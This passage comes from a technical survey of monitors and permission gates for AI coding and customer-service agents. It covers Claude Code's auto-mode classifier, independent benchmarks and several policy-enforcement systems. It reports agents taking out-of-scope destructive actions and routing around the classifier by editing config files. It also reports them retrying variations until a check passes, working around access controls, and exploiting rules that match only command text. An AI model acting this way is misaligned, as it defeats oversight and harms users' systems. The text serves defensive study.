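If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", neither an exact rule nor a policy generated from that vague request can settle whether the user meant the remote copies too. A monitor can refer such questions to a judge. The judge may be a person, usually the user, who approves or refuses the call, or a guard model, which is a separate language model or classifier that compares the call with what the user asked for.

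Claude Code at first asked the user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Over time, many stopped paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

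*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A harness that turns repeated approvals into standing permissions could therefore grant access that nobody has considered.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of these prompts with a guard model that Anthropic calls the classifier. In the March version, a call could take one of three routes:

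1. **Reading and searching.** Tools that cannot change anything run without a check, and so do calls that match a narrow permission the user has set.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also skip the classifier, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of the files.
3. **Everything else.** The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and the start of any subagent, a further agent that takes over part of the task.

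The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive through them. Suppose the agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier never sees the file, but it can still block the post because the user didn't ask for it.

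If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see tool results cannot determine whether the ID came from the cluster's list or the model invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

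The classifier works in two stages. In the fast stage, it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same input in the reasoning stage, with an instruction to think before deciding. Most calls need only the fast stage, which keeps delay and cost low.

Anthropic's March figures show the effect of each stage:

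| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release calls that the fast stage has flagged, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses.

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The 0.4% is based on far more data, but all of it comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may not resemble that of other users.

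In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The request did not mention a force push.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one passed. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of an action is likely to block a similar one.

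### What later versions changed

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. By November 2026 it was the standard setting, and Anthropic's documentation described several other changes:

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | optional preview | starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan |
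| Default classifier model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Input | user's messages and tool calls | also the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, and some facts that the harness looks up |
| Pushing code directly to the main branch | blocked | allowed in the repository where the agent is working, subject to other rules |
| Repeated blocks when no user is present | the run ends | the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues |

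The harness looks up facts to replace some of the information lost with the tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, the harness checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can then assess the command's effect without reading text that an attacker may have written.

A user's request can also override some of the classifier's rules but not others. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. A hard rule forbids sending code or secrets to an outside service, and no request made in auto mode can override it. But the classifier is a model reading rules written in prose, so even a hard rule works only if the model recognises that it applies.

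Users can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier treats it as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation to find the boundary on each check, so the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message, as happened with Yue's instruction. For anything that needs a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, because the harness itself enforces those rules.

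### People and auto mode on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode.

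The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less vigilant during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

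The experiment probably understates how well people would judge commands on their own projects. The testers had none of their own files to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The commands also favoured the classifier, because they were clearly dangerous and didn't require it to decide whether a vague request covered a plausible action. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each judge refused, so the results show only how often each judge approved dangerous ones.

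Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by the setting alone. Fatigue was not the only problem either, since testers rejected only 17% of dangerous commands early on, when they were still fresh.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

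In a third comparison, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that the problem was solved. Attackers can also defeat guard models. Even after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode's classifier, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in a test with Apollo Research.

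### Why an independent test found 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations requests, in which the agent had to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete branches and stored files. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the environment also contained similar jobs that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to change.

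The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden target. Auto mode let 115 of these through, or 81.0%. Part of the reason was the exemption for edits inside the project folder:

| Actions | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
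| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file where the test environment stored its jobs or files. The edit had the same effect as the command but never reached the classifier. Such an edit wouldn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster. But many companies control their infrastructure through configuration files in a project folder, and for them the exemption breaks complete mediation.

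The exemption doesn't explain the 70.3% for actions that the classifier did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between that figure and Anthropic's 17% to the choice of cases. Anthropic used actions from ordinary work that had already seemed wrong to someone, while the benchmark placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

A classifier can also approve out-of-scope actions because it has no way of knowing the rules they break. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code approved 54% of its own agent's out-of-scope actions, Codex 93% and Qwen Code 80%. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output.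 For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that they meant only their own files, which even a more capable classifier couldn't have known.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software it covered. They submitted the recorded actions again, with and without the sentence:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, without → with the sentence | Authorised actions blocked, without → with the sentence |
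|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not achieve. The sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users would often leave something out. Claude Code's figures are also based on only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its classifier checked these actions three times with the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its verdicts on the same actions varied.

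Using a stronger model as the judge didn't reliably help. It didn't reduce the number of actions that Codex and Qwen Code missed. Claude Code missed fewer with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but only because the model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and the harness blocks an action when there is no verdict.

Tool results, however, helped the judges once the request stated its scope. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, with the owner's name given only in an earlier listing. In a common test procedure with several models, the judges missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. This qualifies Anthropic's view that the classifier rarely needs such results. For job cancellations, the harness could look up the owner itself, as it already does with unsaved work.

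Some errors remained even when the judge had interpreted the limits correctly. In one round, Codex's checker gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation and a medium rating for risk, then approved 16 of them. In nearly all of these cases, its stated reason was that the action was small or reversible. A fixed rule to refuse any action with a low authorisation rating could prevent this.

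### Google's check on intent and company rules

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, apply a guard model to any company agent that runs behind its gateway. Google Cloud's documentation describes the process:

1. The gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent's harness.
2. A policy engine receives the proposed tool call, the user's prompt, the conversation history, the list of tools and the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English.
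3. A language model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If the call passes both checks, the response continues unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a denial message and a reason.

Google's engine has the model interpret the English rule on each call, while AWS's translator turns English into Cedar before deployment. Google's approach avoids translation errors, but the rule can't be analysed in advance.

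*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent with one rule: unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The rule allows an email to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the check on intent blocks the deletion, even though the rule doesn't cover it.

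A list of permitted addresses could stop the email to the investor, but it would also stop every harmless email to that person. The language model can judge whether a message contains quarterly results, even in paraphrase. Other examples in Google's documentation, such as an $80 limit on refunds, don't need this ability. Cedar would compare the refund with the limit correctly every time, and a language model might not.

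Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run without enforcement first. The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which applications use to display text as the model writes it, so a company that relies on the check has to turn streaming off for its agents. If the conversation history includes tool results, injected text can reach the judge as well as the agent. Anthropic avoids this risk by withholding tool results from the judge.

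### A gate with a probability threshold

A guard model that writes out its reasoning is slow and expensive to consult at every step. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that instead uses a decision model, which takes a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each without generating text. JevAct's judgements cost an estimated $0.0017 per task at most, compared with $0.0127 to $0.0231 for two commercial language models in the same role.

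Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical rule for combining the answers, and code for facts such as dates and amounts. For an airline, the result was 86 questions about six tools, of which the researchers later dropped 17. When the agent proposes a change to a booking, the gate does the following:

1. The code checks the proposed call against earlier tool results.
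2. The decision model answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation.
3. An answer counts as "no" only if *P*(yes) ≤ 0.05. Otherwise it counts as "yes".
4. The gate flags the call if the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the rule. The agent then receives feedback and may revise the call.

The threshold is low enough to let the agent act even when the customer probably hasn't confirmed. If the model puts the probability of confirmation at 0.20, the answer still counts as "yes" and the cancellation can go ahead.

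Whether this is sensible depends on the costs. Let *q* be the probability that a call is wrong, *L* the loss from allowing a wrong call and *C* the cost of blocking a correct one. Blocking is better on average when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

For a call that depends on a single question, JevAct blocks when *q* is at least 0.95. That threshold would be best if a false refusal did 19 times as much harm as a wrong action. If a wrong payment would lose $2,000 and a false refusal might cost the user $20 in lost time, the threshold should be about 0.01. These calculations assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, which the researchers do not take for granted.

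JevAct is also unsuitable as a security control because, after two revisions of a change to a booking, the next proposal runs without a check. An agent that keeps proposing a forbidden call will eventually execute it. The researchers wanted to help agents complete tasks correctly without blocking them indefinitely, and they measured success by that goal.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, they tested the parts of the gate separately:

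| Configuration | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change flagged once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the code. The decision model added four percentage points, which is two tasks out of 50 in a single trial. With a different agent, gpt-oss-120b, asking for a second look at every change helped as much as the full gate. The gate also could not have caught 42 of the 101 incorrect calls in the development data, because its questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for.

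### Letting the judge only narrow what rules allow

A rule gives the same verdict on the same input, and people can analyse it before relying on it, but it can't detect that a polite email gives away quarterly results. A judge can, but its verdicts may vary, and it may be deceived or lack information it needs. The two can be combined, as fixed permissions and a runtime policy can, by requiring both to approve every call.

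Let *A*(*P*) again be the set of calls that the rules allow, and let *J* be the set that the judge accepts. The calls that run are

*A*(*P*) ∩ *J* ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If the judge accepts everything, the system is as safe as the rules alone. This is true of Sapien's yes-or-no questions and of Google's design, whose check cannot grant access that the company's ordinary permissions deny.

Claude Code works differently. If *A* is the set of calls that run without review and *D* the set that the user's deny rules forbid, then, leaving aside calls that always require a prompt, the calls that run are roughly

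(*A* ∪ *J*) \ *D*.

The classifier's approval is enough for any call outside *D*, so the agent can use commands that nobody anticipated, which programmers need. But a deceived classifier could let through everything that the deny rules don't cover, so firm protection depends on those rules and the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that rules that match a command's text can miss the same action written another way, such as `git -C <dir> push`. FORGE's rule for `git push` has a similar weakness.

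The stricter arrangement suits the refund agent. Suppose three people paid the user last week, and the user asks the agent to refund "the one who paid me for the tickets". A rule can require that the recipient and the amount match a single incoming payment that the user hasn't already refunded. A guard model can then read the payment notes and judge which payment was for the tickets. If a misleading note leads it to choose the wrong payment, the wrong person gets their own money back, but the rule still blocks the $2,000 transfer to a stranger.

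Each additional check can also block legitimate calls. If the rules wrongly block 3% of them and the judge 2%, together they block up to 5%. So it makes sense to use the judge only for calls whose meaning matters and to handle the rest with rules.

Even fewer calls need to go to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying deny rules first, then rules that approve low-risk actions, and asking a person only about what remains. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its experiment, because checking one important change that the user expects is different from noticing one bad command among dozens. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely sent back for improvements,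 but the higher rate suggests that people engage with a decision about the whole task.

The prompt should also show what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approval system that uses a sandbox to give a model a short report of a command's effects. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the program also overwrote the project's source code. With the report, the approver could see the overwritten file, and it blocked the command. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. A person could use such a report too.

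A person's knowledge may be most useful before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with the scope stated in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Auto mode, however, currently encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. For the branches, one question at the start would be enough, and an answer such as "only mine, and only on this machine" would guide both the agent and the classifier.

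## What happens after a call is refused

When a monitor blocks a call, the harness still has to return something to the model. That text takes the place of the tool's result, and the model chooses its next call with it in view. A refusal can therefore lead the agent to a correct call or push it into a risky detour. The harness can respond in several ways:

| Response | When it suits | In the refund task |
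|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | further attempts are dangerous or pointless | the agent keeps proposing a $2,000 transfer to a stranger |
| Explain, and let the agent retry | the agent can supply what is missing | it proposed the payment before reading the transactions |
| Ask a person | only the user knows the answer | two people sent money last week |
| Substitute a safer call | a weaker action still helps the user | the harness prepares the payment for the user to confirm in the bank's app |
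| Undo earlier steps | an earlier change is reversible and makes no sense alone | the agent moved $40 from savings for a refund that the monitor then blocked |

The monitor in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) can allow a call, deny it, require approval or transform it, for instance by removing a password from the output. It returns a reason for each denial and a hint for fixing the call, and it limits retries.

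A substitution has to be visible to the model. If the harness saves an email as a draft but reports success, the model will tell the user that the email was sent.

When an agent works unattended, the system usually explains the refusal and lets the agent retry. Tiffany and colleagues return denials to the agent because sending each one to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto the user.

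### Writing a useful refusal

A bare "permission denied" gives the model little information for deciding what to do next. Sapien's refusals name the argument that failed and the check it failed, and include the check's source code. FORGE's refusals also suggest a next step. When FORGE blocked the coding agent's push, for example, the message told the agent to run a security scan on its recent changes.

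If the refund agent takes Dana's name from an old email and skips the lookup, a useful refusal might read:

```
BLOCKED: send_money(recipient="Dana", amount=40)
No money has left the account.
Reason: the payment must match one received last week,
and this run has not read the transaction list.
Next step: call list_transactions, then try again.
```

The second line matters because the model might otherwise assume that the payment went through, or that it failed halfway.

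The $2,000 transfer to a stranger needs a different message. No extra step would make that payment legitimate, so the refusal should direct the agent back to the user's request without suggesting a retry. It also shouldn't quote the stranger's payment note, since that would put the injected instruction into the agent's context again.

A detailed refusal can help a hijacked agent too. The detail does little harm if the rule checks the call's effect. An agent gains nothing from learning that a recipient must appear in the bank's records if it cannot change those records. But if a rule only looks for the words `git push`, an agent that learns this from the refusal knows what to avoid writing.

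The suggested step can also be bad. In the drug-safety trial, FORGE's instruction to agents was to keep requesting approval until they got it. All of them recovered, but a human supervisor would get a stream of identical requests from agents following the same instruction.

Limiting what the model sees when it retries sometimes helps. After FORGE blocked the answer about Alex's doctor's appointments, the model received only its rejected answer and the reason for the refusal. Without the private records, it could remove details but had no source for new ones.

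### When following the rules is part of the task

Every policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested on AgentDojo reduced the number of completed tasks. But in some jobs breaking a rule is itself a failure, so refusing a call can keep the task from failing.

τ²-Bench tests such jobs. A language model plays a customer who contacts an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. Afterwards, a program compares the final records with the correct ones. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer certain facts. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, classify 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent must avoid a forbidden change. In the other 26 it must complete a permitted one.

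The benchmark also measures consistency. If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimated chance that *k* runs all succeed is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A task with three successes in four runs scores 0.75 for one run, 0.5 for two and 0 for four. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each with FORGE and four times without, for 1,968 runs in each condition. Every agent had the company's policy in its prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding enforcement to instructions.

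| Success without → with FORGE | Airline, one run | Airline, all four runs | Retail, one run | Retail, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% | 82.9% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% | 74.6% → 77.2% |
| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

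Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, the weakest of the three on these tasks. Enforcement raised the average running time by less than 7% and the cost by less than 4%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and enforcement can help less when a model breaks fewer rules.

Many of the refused calls had an obvious correction. In 24 cases the agent tried to send a shop refund to a payment method the policy didn't allow, and in 22 it tried to add bags the airline customer hadn't requested.

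These scores don't reflect every violation that enforcement prevents, because the benchmark doesn't check the whole policy. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs received full marks.

### The larger gains on tasks with a refusal

Palumbo and colleagues also report much larger gains on a subset of tasks. They treated each combination of task and model as a pair, and separated the pairs in which FORGE blocked a call in at least one of the four enforced runs:

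| | Airline success, without → with FORGE | Retail success, without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| At least one call blocked | 38.6% → 69.7% (33 pairs) | 74.0% → 82.3% (72 pairs) |
| No call blocked | 84.8% → 84.8% (117 pairs) | 89.5% → 88.8% (270 pairs) |

The 31.1-point airline gain on the 33 pairs accounts for the whole overall improvement, since those pairs are 22% of the total and 22% of 31.1 points is 6.8 points. This supports the idea that the refusals caused the improvement. Gemini's decline in airline is probably due to chance, since it came entirely from tasks where FORGE blocked nothing.

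The size of the gain within the subset is less reliable because the enforced runs determined which tasks went into it. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden cancellation in one run out of four, on average. Some sets of four runs will include an attempt, and others won't. A task entered the subset only if its enforced runs included an attempt, regardless of what happened in its unenforced runs. The enforced runs in the subset therefore contain more attempts than a fresh set would, so they aren't directly comparable with the unenforced runs.

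This selection could bias the estimate in either direction. It makes enforcement look worse than it is if refusals tend to spoil runs, and better if they tend to put the agent on the right track. Based on the published counts, the bias may favor enforcement in airline, where 52 of 68 runs with a refusal succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 other enforced runs in the subset. In retail the two rates were almost equal. A fairer method would also apply the policy to recordings of the unenforced runs, and select every task where it blocked a call in an enforced run or would have blocked one in an unenforced run. The overall averages avoid this bias because they include every task.

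### Small checks on the current records

A much simpler monitor produced a similar improvement. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied what they call silent wrong states. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the company's policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation, the tool reports success and nothing in the run shows a mistake. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent wrong states.

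The researchers added four checks, which they call gates. Each is a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates use no language model and change no records. To audit them, the researchers compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a rejection as correct if the solution also avoided that call:

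| Gate | What it rejects | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | cancelling a booking that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown make ineligible | 161 of 161 |
| Read first | changing a record that the agent hasn't read in the session | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | removing bags or charging the wrong price for them | 2 of 42 |
| Passenger count | changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |

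With all four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded five times out of five rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In a test of these four gates and a fifth candidate, it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A deterministic check can be consistently wrong, as the baggage gate was 95% of the time.

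The cancellation gate was especially useful when a customer lied, because it takes the facts from the database rather than from the customer. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16.

With GPT-5.2, the gates raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues treat this as suggestive because they ran each task only five times and didn't repeat the experiment. But another monitor, FORGE, also improved the same model's results on the same set of tasks, by 14.5 points.

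The gates also failed in some cases. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks where gates rejected calls. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected retries that the shop's own tools would have accepted. Those tools already reject many forbidden calls, so the gates added little. This may also explain why FORGE's gain was so much smaller in retail than in airline.

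Selecting tasks can exaggerate a result. In one experiment, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks with many of the errors that the gates prevent, but only 12.4 points on all 50 tasks.

The gates were written and tested on the same tasks, so the result may not carry over fully to new ones. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the block and how much from the explanation. With one agent in JevAct's test, just asking for a second look worked as well as the full gate.

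### Guidance before the agent makes a mistake

A gate acts only when the agent proposes a call. Much of a telecom agent's work is asking the customer to check a setting, explaining what to change, and confirming that the change worked. An agent can skip one of these steps without proposing a call that the gate could block.

PolicyGuide therefore follows the whole conversation. Before deployment, a model turns the company's policy into a graph whose nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting consent. During the conversation, a second model, the verifier, works as follows:

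1. Each time the customer writes, the verifier lists the open requests and finds where each one stands in the graph.
2. It moves forward through the graph until it reaches a step that hasn't been completed. It accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, but takes consent from the customer's messages.
3. The harness gives the agent a message describing that step, and stores the position for the next turn.
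4. If the agent proposes a change that the graph doesn't yet allow, the harness removes the call and the verifier gives new guidance.

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard, a guard model that checks only calls that change records:

| Tasks that succeeded in all four runs | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
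| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The telecom result shows the limits of refusing calls. PolicyGuard barely improved on having no guard, while PolicyGuide tripled the score. In a smaller test with 40 telecom tasks, agents scored 25.0% without guidance and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. They scored only 32.5% with the graph in their prompt but no verifier, and 35.0% with a verifier that had the written policy but no graph. The improvement therefore depended on combining an explicit procedure with a separate component that tracked it.

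In retail, the gain was too small to be statistically significant. PolicyGuide also costs about $0.40 per conversation, whereas an entire airline or retail conversation in FORGE's experiment cost about $0.26 on average. In 10 of the 18 failed runs that Kang and colleagues examined, the verifier handed the customer to a human too early. In the other eight, the agent failed to make a transfer it should have made.

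PolicyGuide can't guarantee that an agent follows the rules. After it removes one unauthorised call, it stops intercepting calls until the customer writes again, so an agent that immediately repeats the call can carry it out. This limit is meant to prevent endless blocking, but it means PolicyGuide can only guide agents that cooperate. A company would still need a monitor that refuses a forbidden payment every time an agent attempts it.

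### When a refusal ends the task

In the same study, Kang and colleagues found evidence that enforcement can do harm. They tested ToolGuard, which turns company documents into code, on all 50 airline tasks. ToolGuard raised agents' success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where they had to avoid a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that called for a permitted change. ToolGuard's developers had left tasks that called for a permitted change out of their earlier test.

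Agents also differ greatly in how often they complete a task after a refusal:

| Monitor and test | Runs with a refusal that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| FORGE, τ²-Bench retail | 108 of 131 (82%) |
| FORGE, τ²-Bench airline | 52 of 68 (76%) |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| FORGE with its provenance policy, AgentDojo | 36 of 151 (24%) |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy, AgentDojo | 10 of 287 (3%) |

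The AgentDojo figures cover tasks without attacks. Some of these runs would have failed without the monitor too, so the table doesn't measure the harm done by refusals. It does suggest, though, that recovery depends on whether the agent still has a permitted way to finish the task. A customer-service agent can often ask for a missing confirmation or choose the correct refund method. But under the FIDES policy, an agent whose context has become untrusted can't take a consequential action, whatever explanation it receives.

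Sapien's results show the same contrast at the level of single calls. On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues found that agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 denials (31%) with an allowed call. Most of those denials blocked the action the user had requested, such as changing a payment's amount or sending a particular email. If the policy wrongly blocks that action, the agent has no other way to do the task, so it either repeats the call or gives up.

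Refusals were much rarer on AgentDojo (0.14 per task) than on Toolathlon (2.16). This helps explain why Sapien caused few task failures on either benchmark, even though agents recovered from refusals so differently on the two.

Sigdel and Baral measured a much steeper loss when they replayed recorded sequences of tool calls with errors and unsafe arguments inserted. Their strictest policy blocked 68.1% of the unsafe calls, but the share of completed tasks fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. No language model took part, so nothing could read a refusal and work out a new plan. The results are weak evidence of what an agent would achieve, but they show how much strict rules can reduce task completion for a program that cannot adapt.

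An agent that adapts too freely is also dangerous. Jha and colleagues found that agents facing ordinary errors often searched where they shouldn't or worked around access controls. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and unsafe behaviour was more common in the longer runs. Stopping an agent after a set number of steps prevented some of this behaviour but also kept many legitimate tasks from being completed. These errors were not policy refusals, so the rates don't apply directly to refusals. But a refusal is also an obstacle, and an agent that can't use `send_money` may look for another way to pay.

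The monitor therefore has to cover the alternative routes as well as the obvious one. The harness should also limit retries. On Toolathlon, some agents restricted by an allowlist kept asking for a missing tool until they hit the 200-attempt limit. A lower limit would have saved time and brought the problem to the user sooner.

### Tasks left half done

A monitor usually checks one call at a time, so it can allow the first part of a task and refuse the second. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move them to a later flight, and the agent cancels the old booking before it reserves the new one. If the monitor refuses the reservation, the customer has no flight. Both decisions may be correct under the policy, but the customer is worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

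In the τ²-Bench shop, the policy forbids further changes to an order once an agent has changed its items. If a customer wants different items and a new delivery address, the agent has to change the address first. If it changes the items first, FORGE refuses the address change and the new items go to the old address. FORGE blocked 15 calls because an earlier change had locked the order. Even a perfect explanation of the refusal can't help the agent make the blocked change, because the order is already locked.

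The best protection is to put steps that can't be undone as late as possible. The airline's agent could reserve the new flight before it cancels the old one, if the airline briefly allows both bookings. It could also get any approvals before making the first change. When a call's arguments are already known, the harness could have the monitor check the call in advance, for instance through Sapien's `can_advance` function. But this doesn't work for a payment whose amount the agent hasn't looked up yet.

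A company can also offer a single tool that either changes the whole booking or leaves it untouched. Database engineers call this kind of operation a transaction. The agent no longer has to deal with a partly changed booking, but someone has to build the tool, and it can't span two companies that don't cooperate.

If the agent has already made the first change, it may be able to reverse it, but the policy has to allow the reversing call too. In the Sapien policy for the refund, the state "paid" permits no further calls, so the agent couldn't correct a mistaken payment even if the bank offered a way. Many actions can't truly be reversed. For example, an agent can send a second email to apologise for the first, but the recipient has still read the first one.

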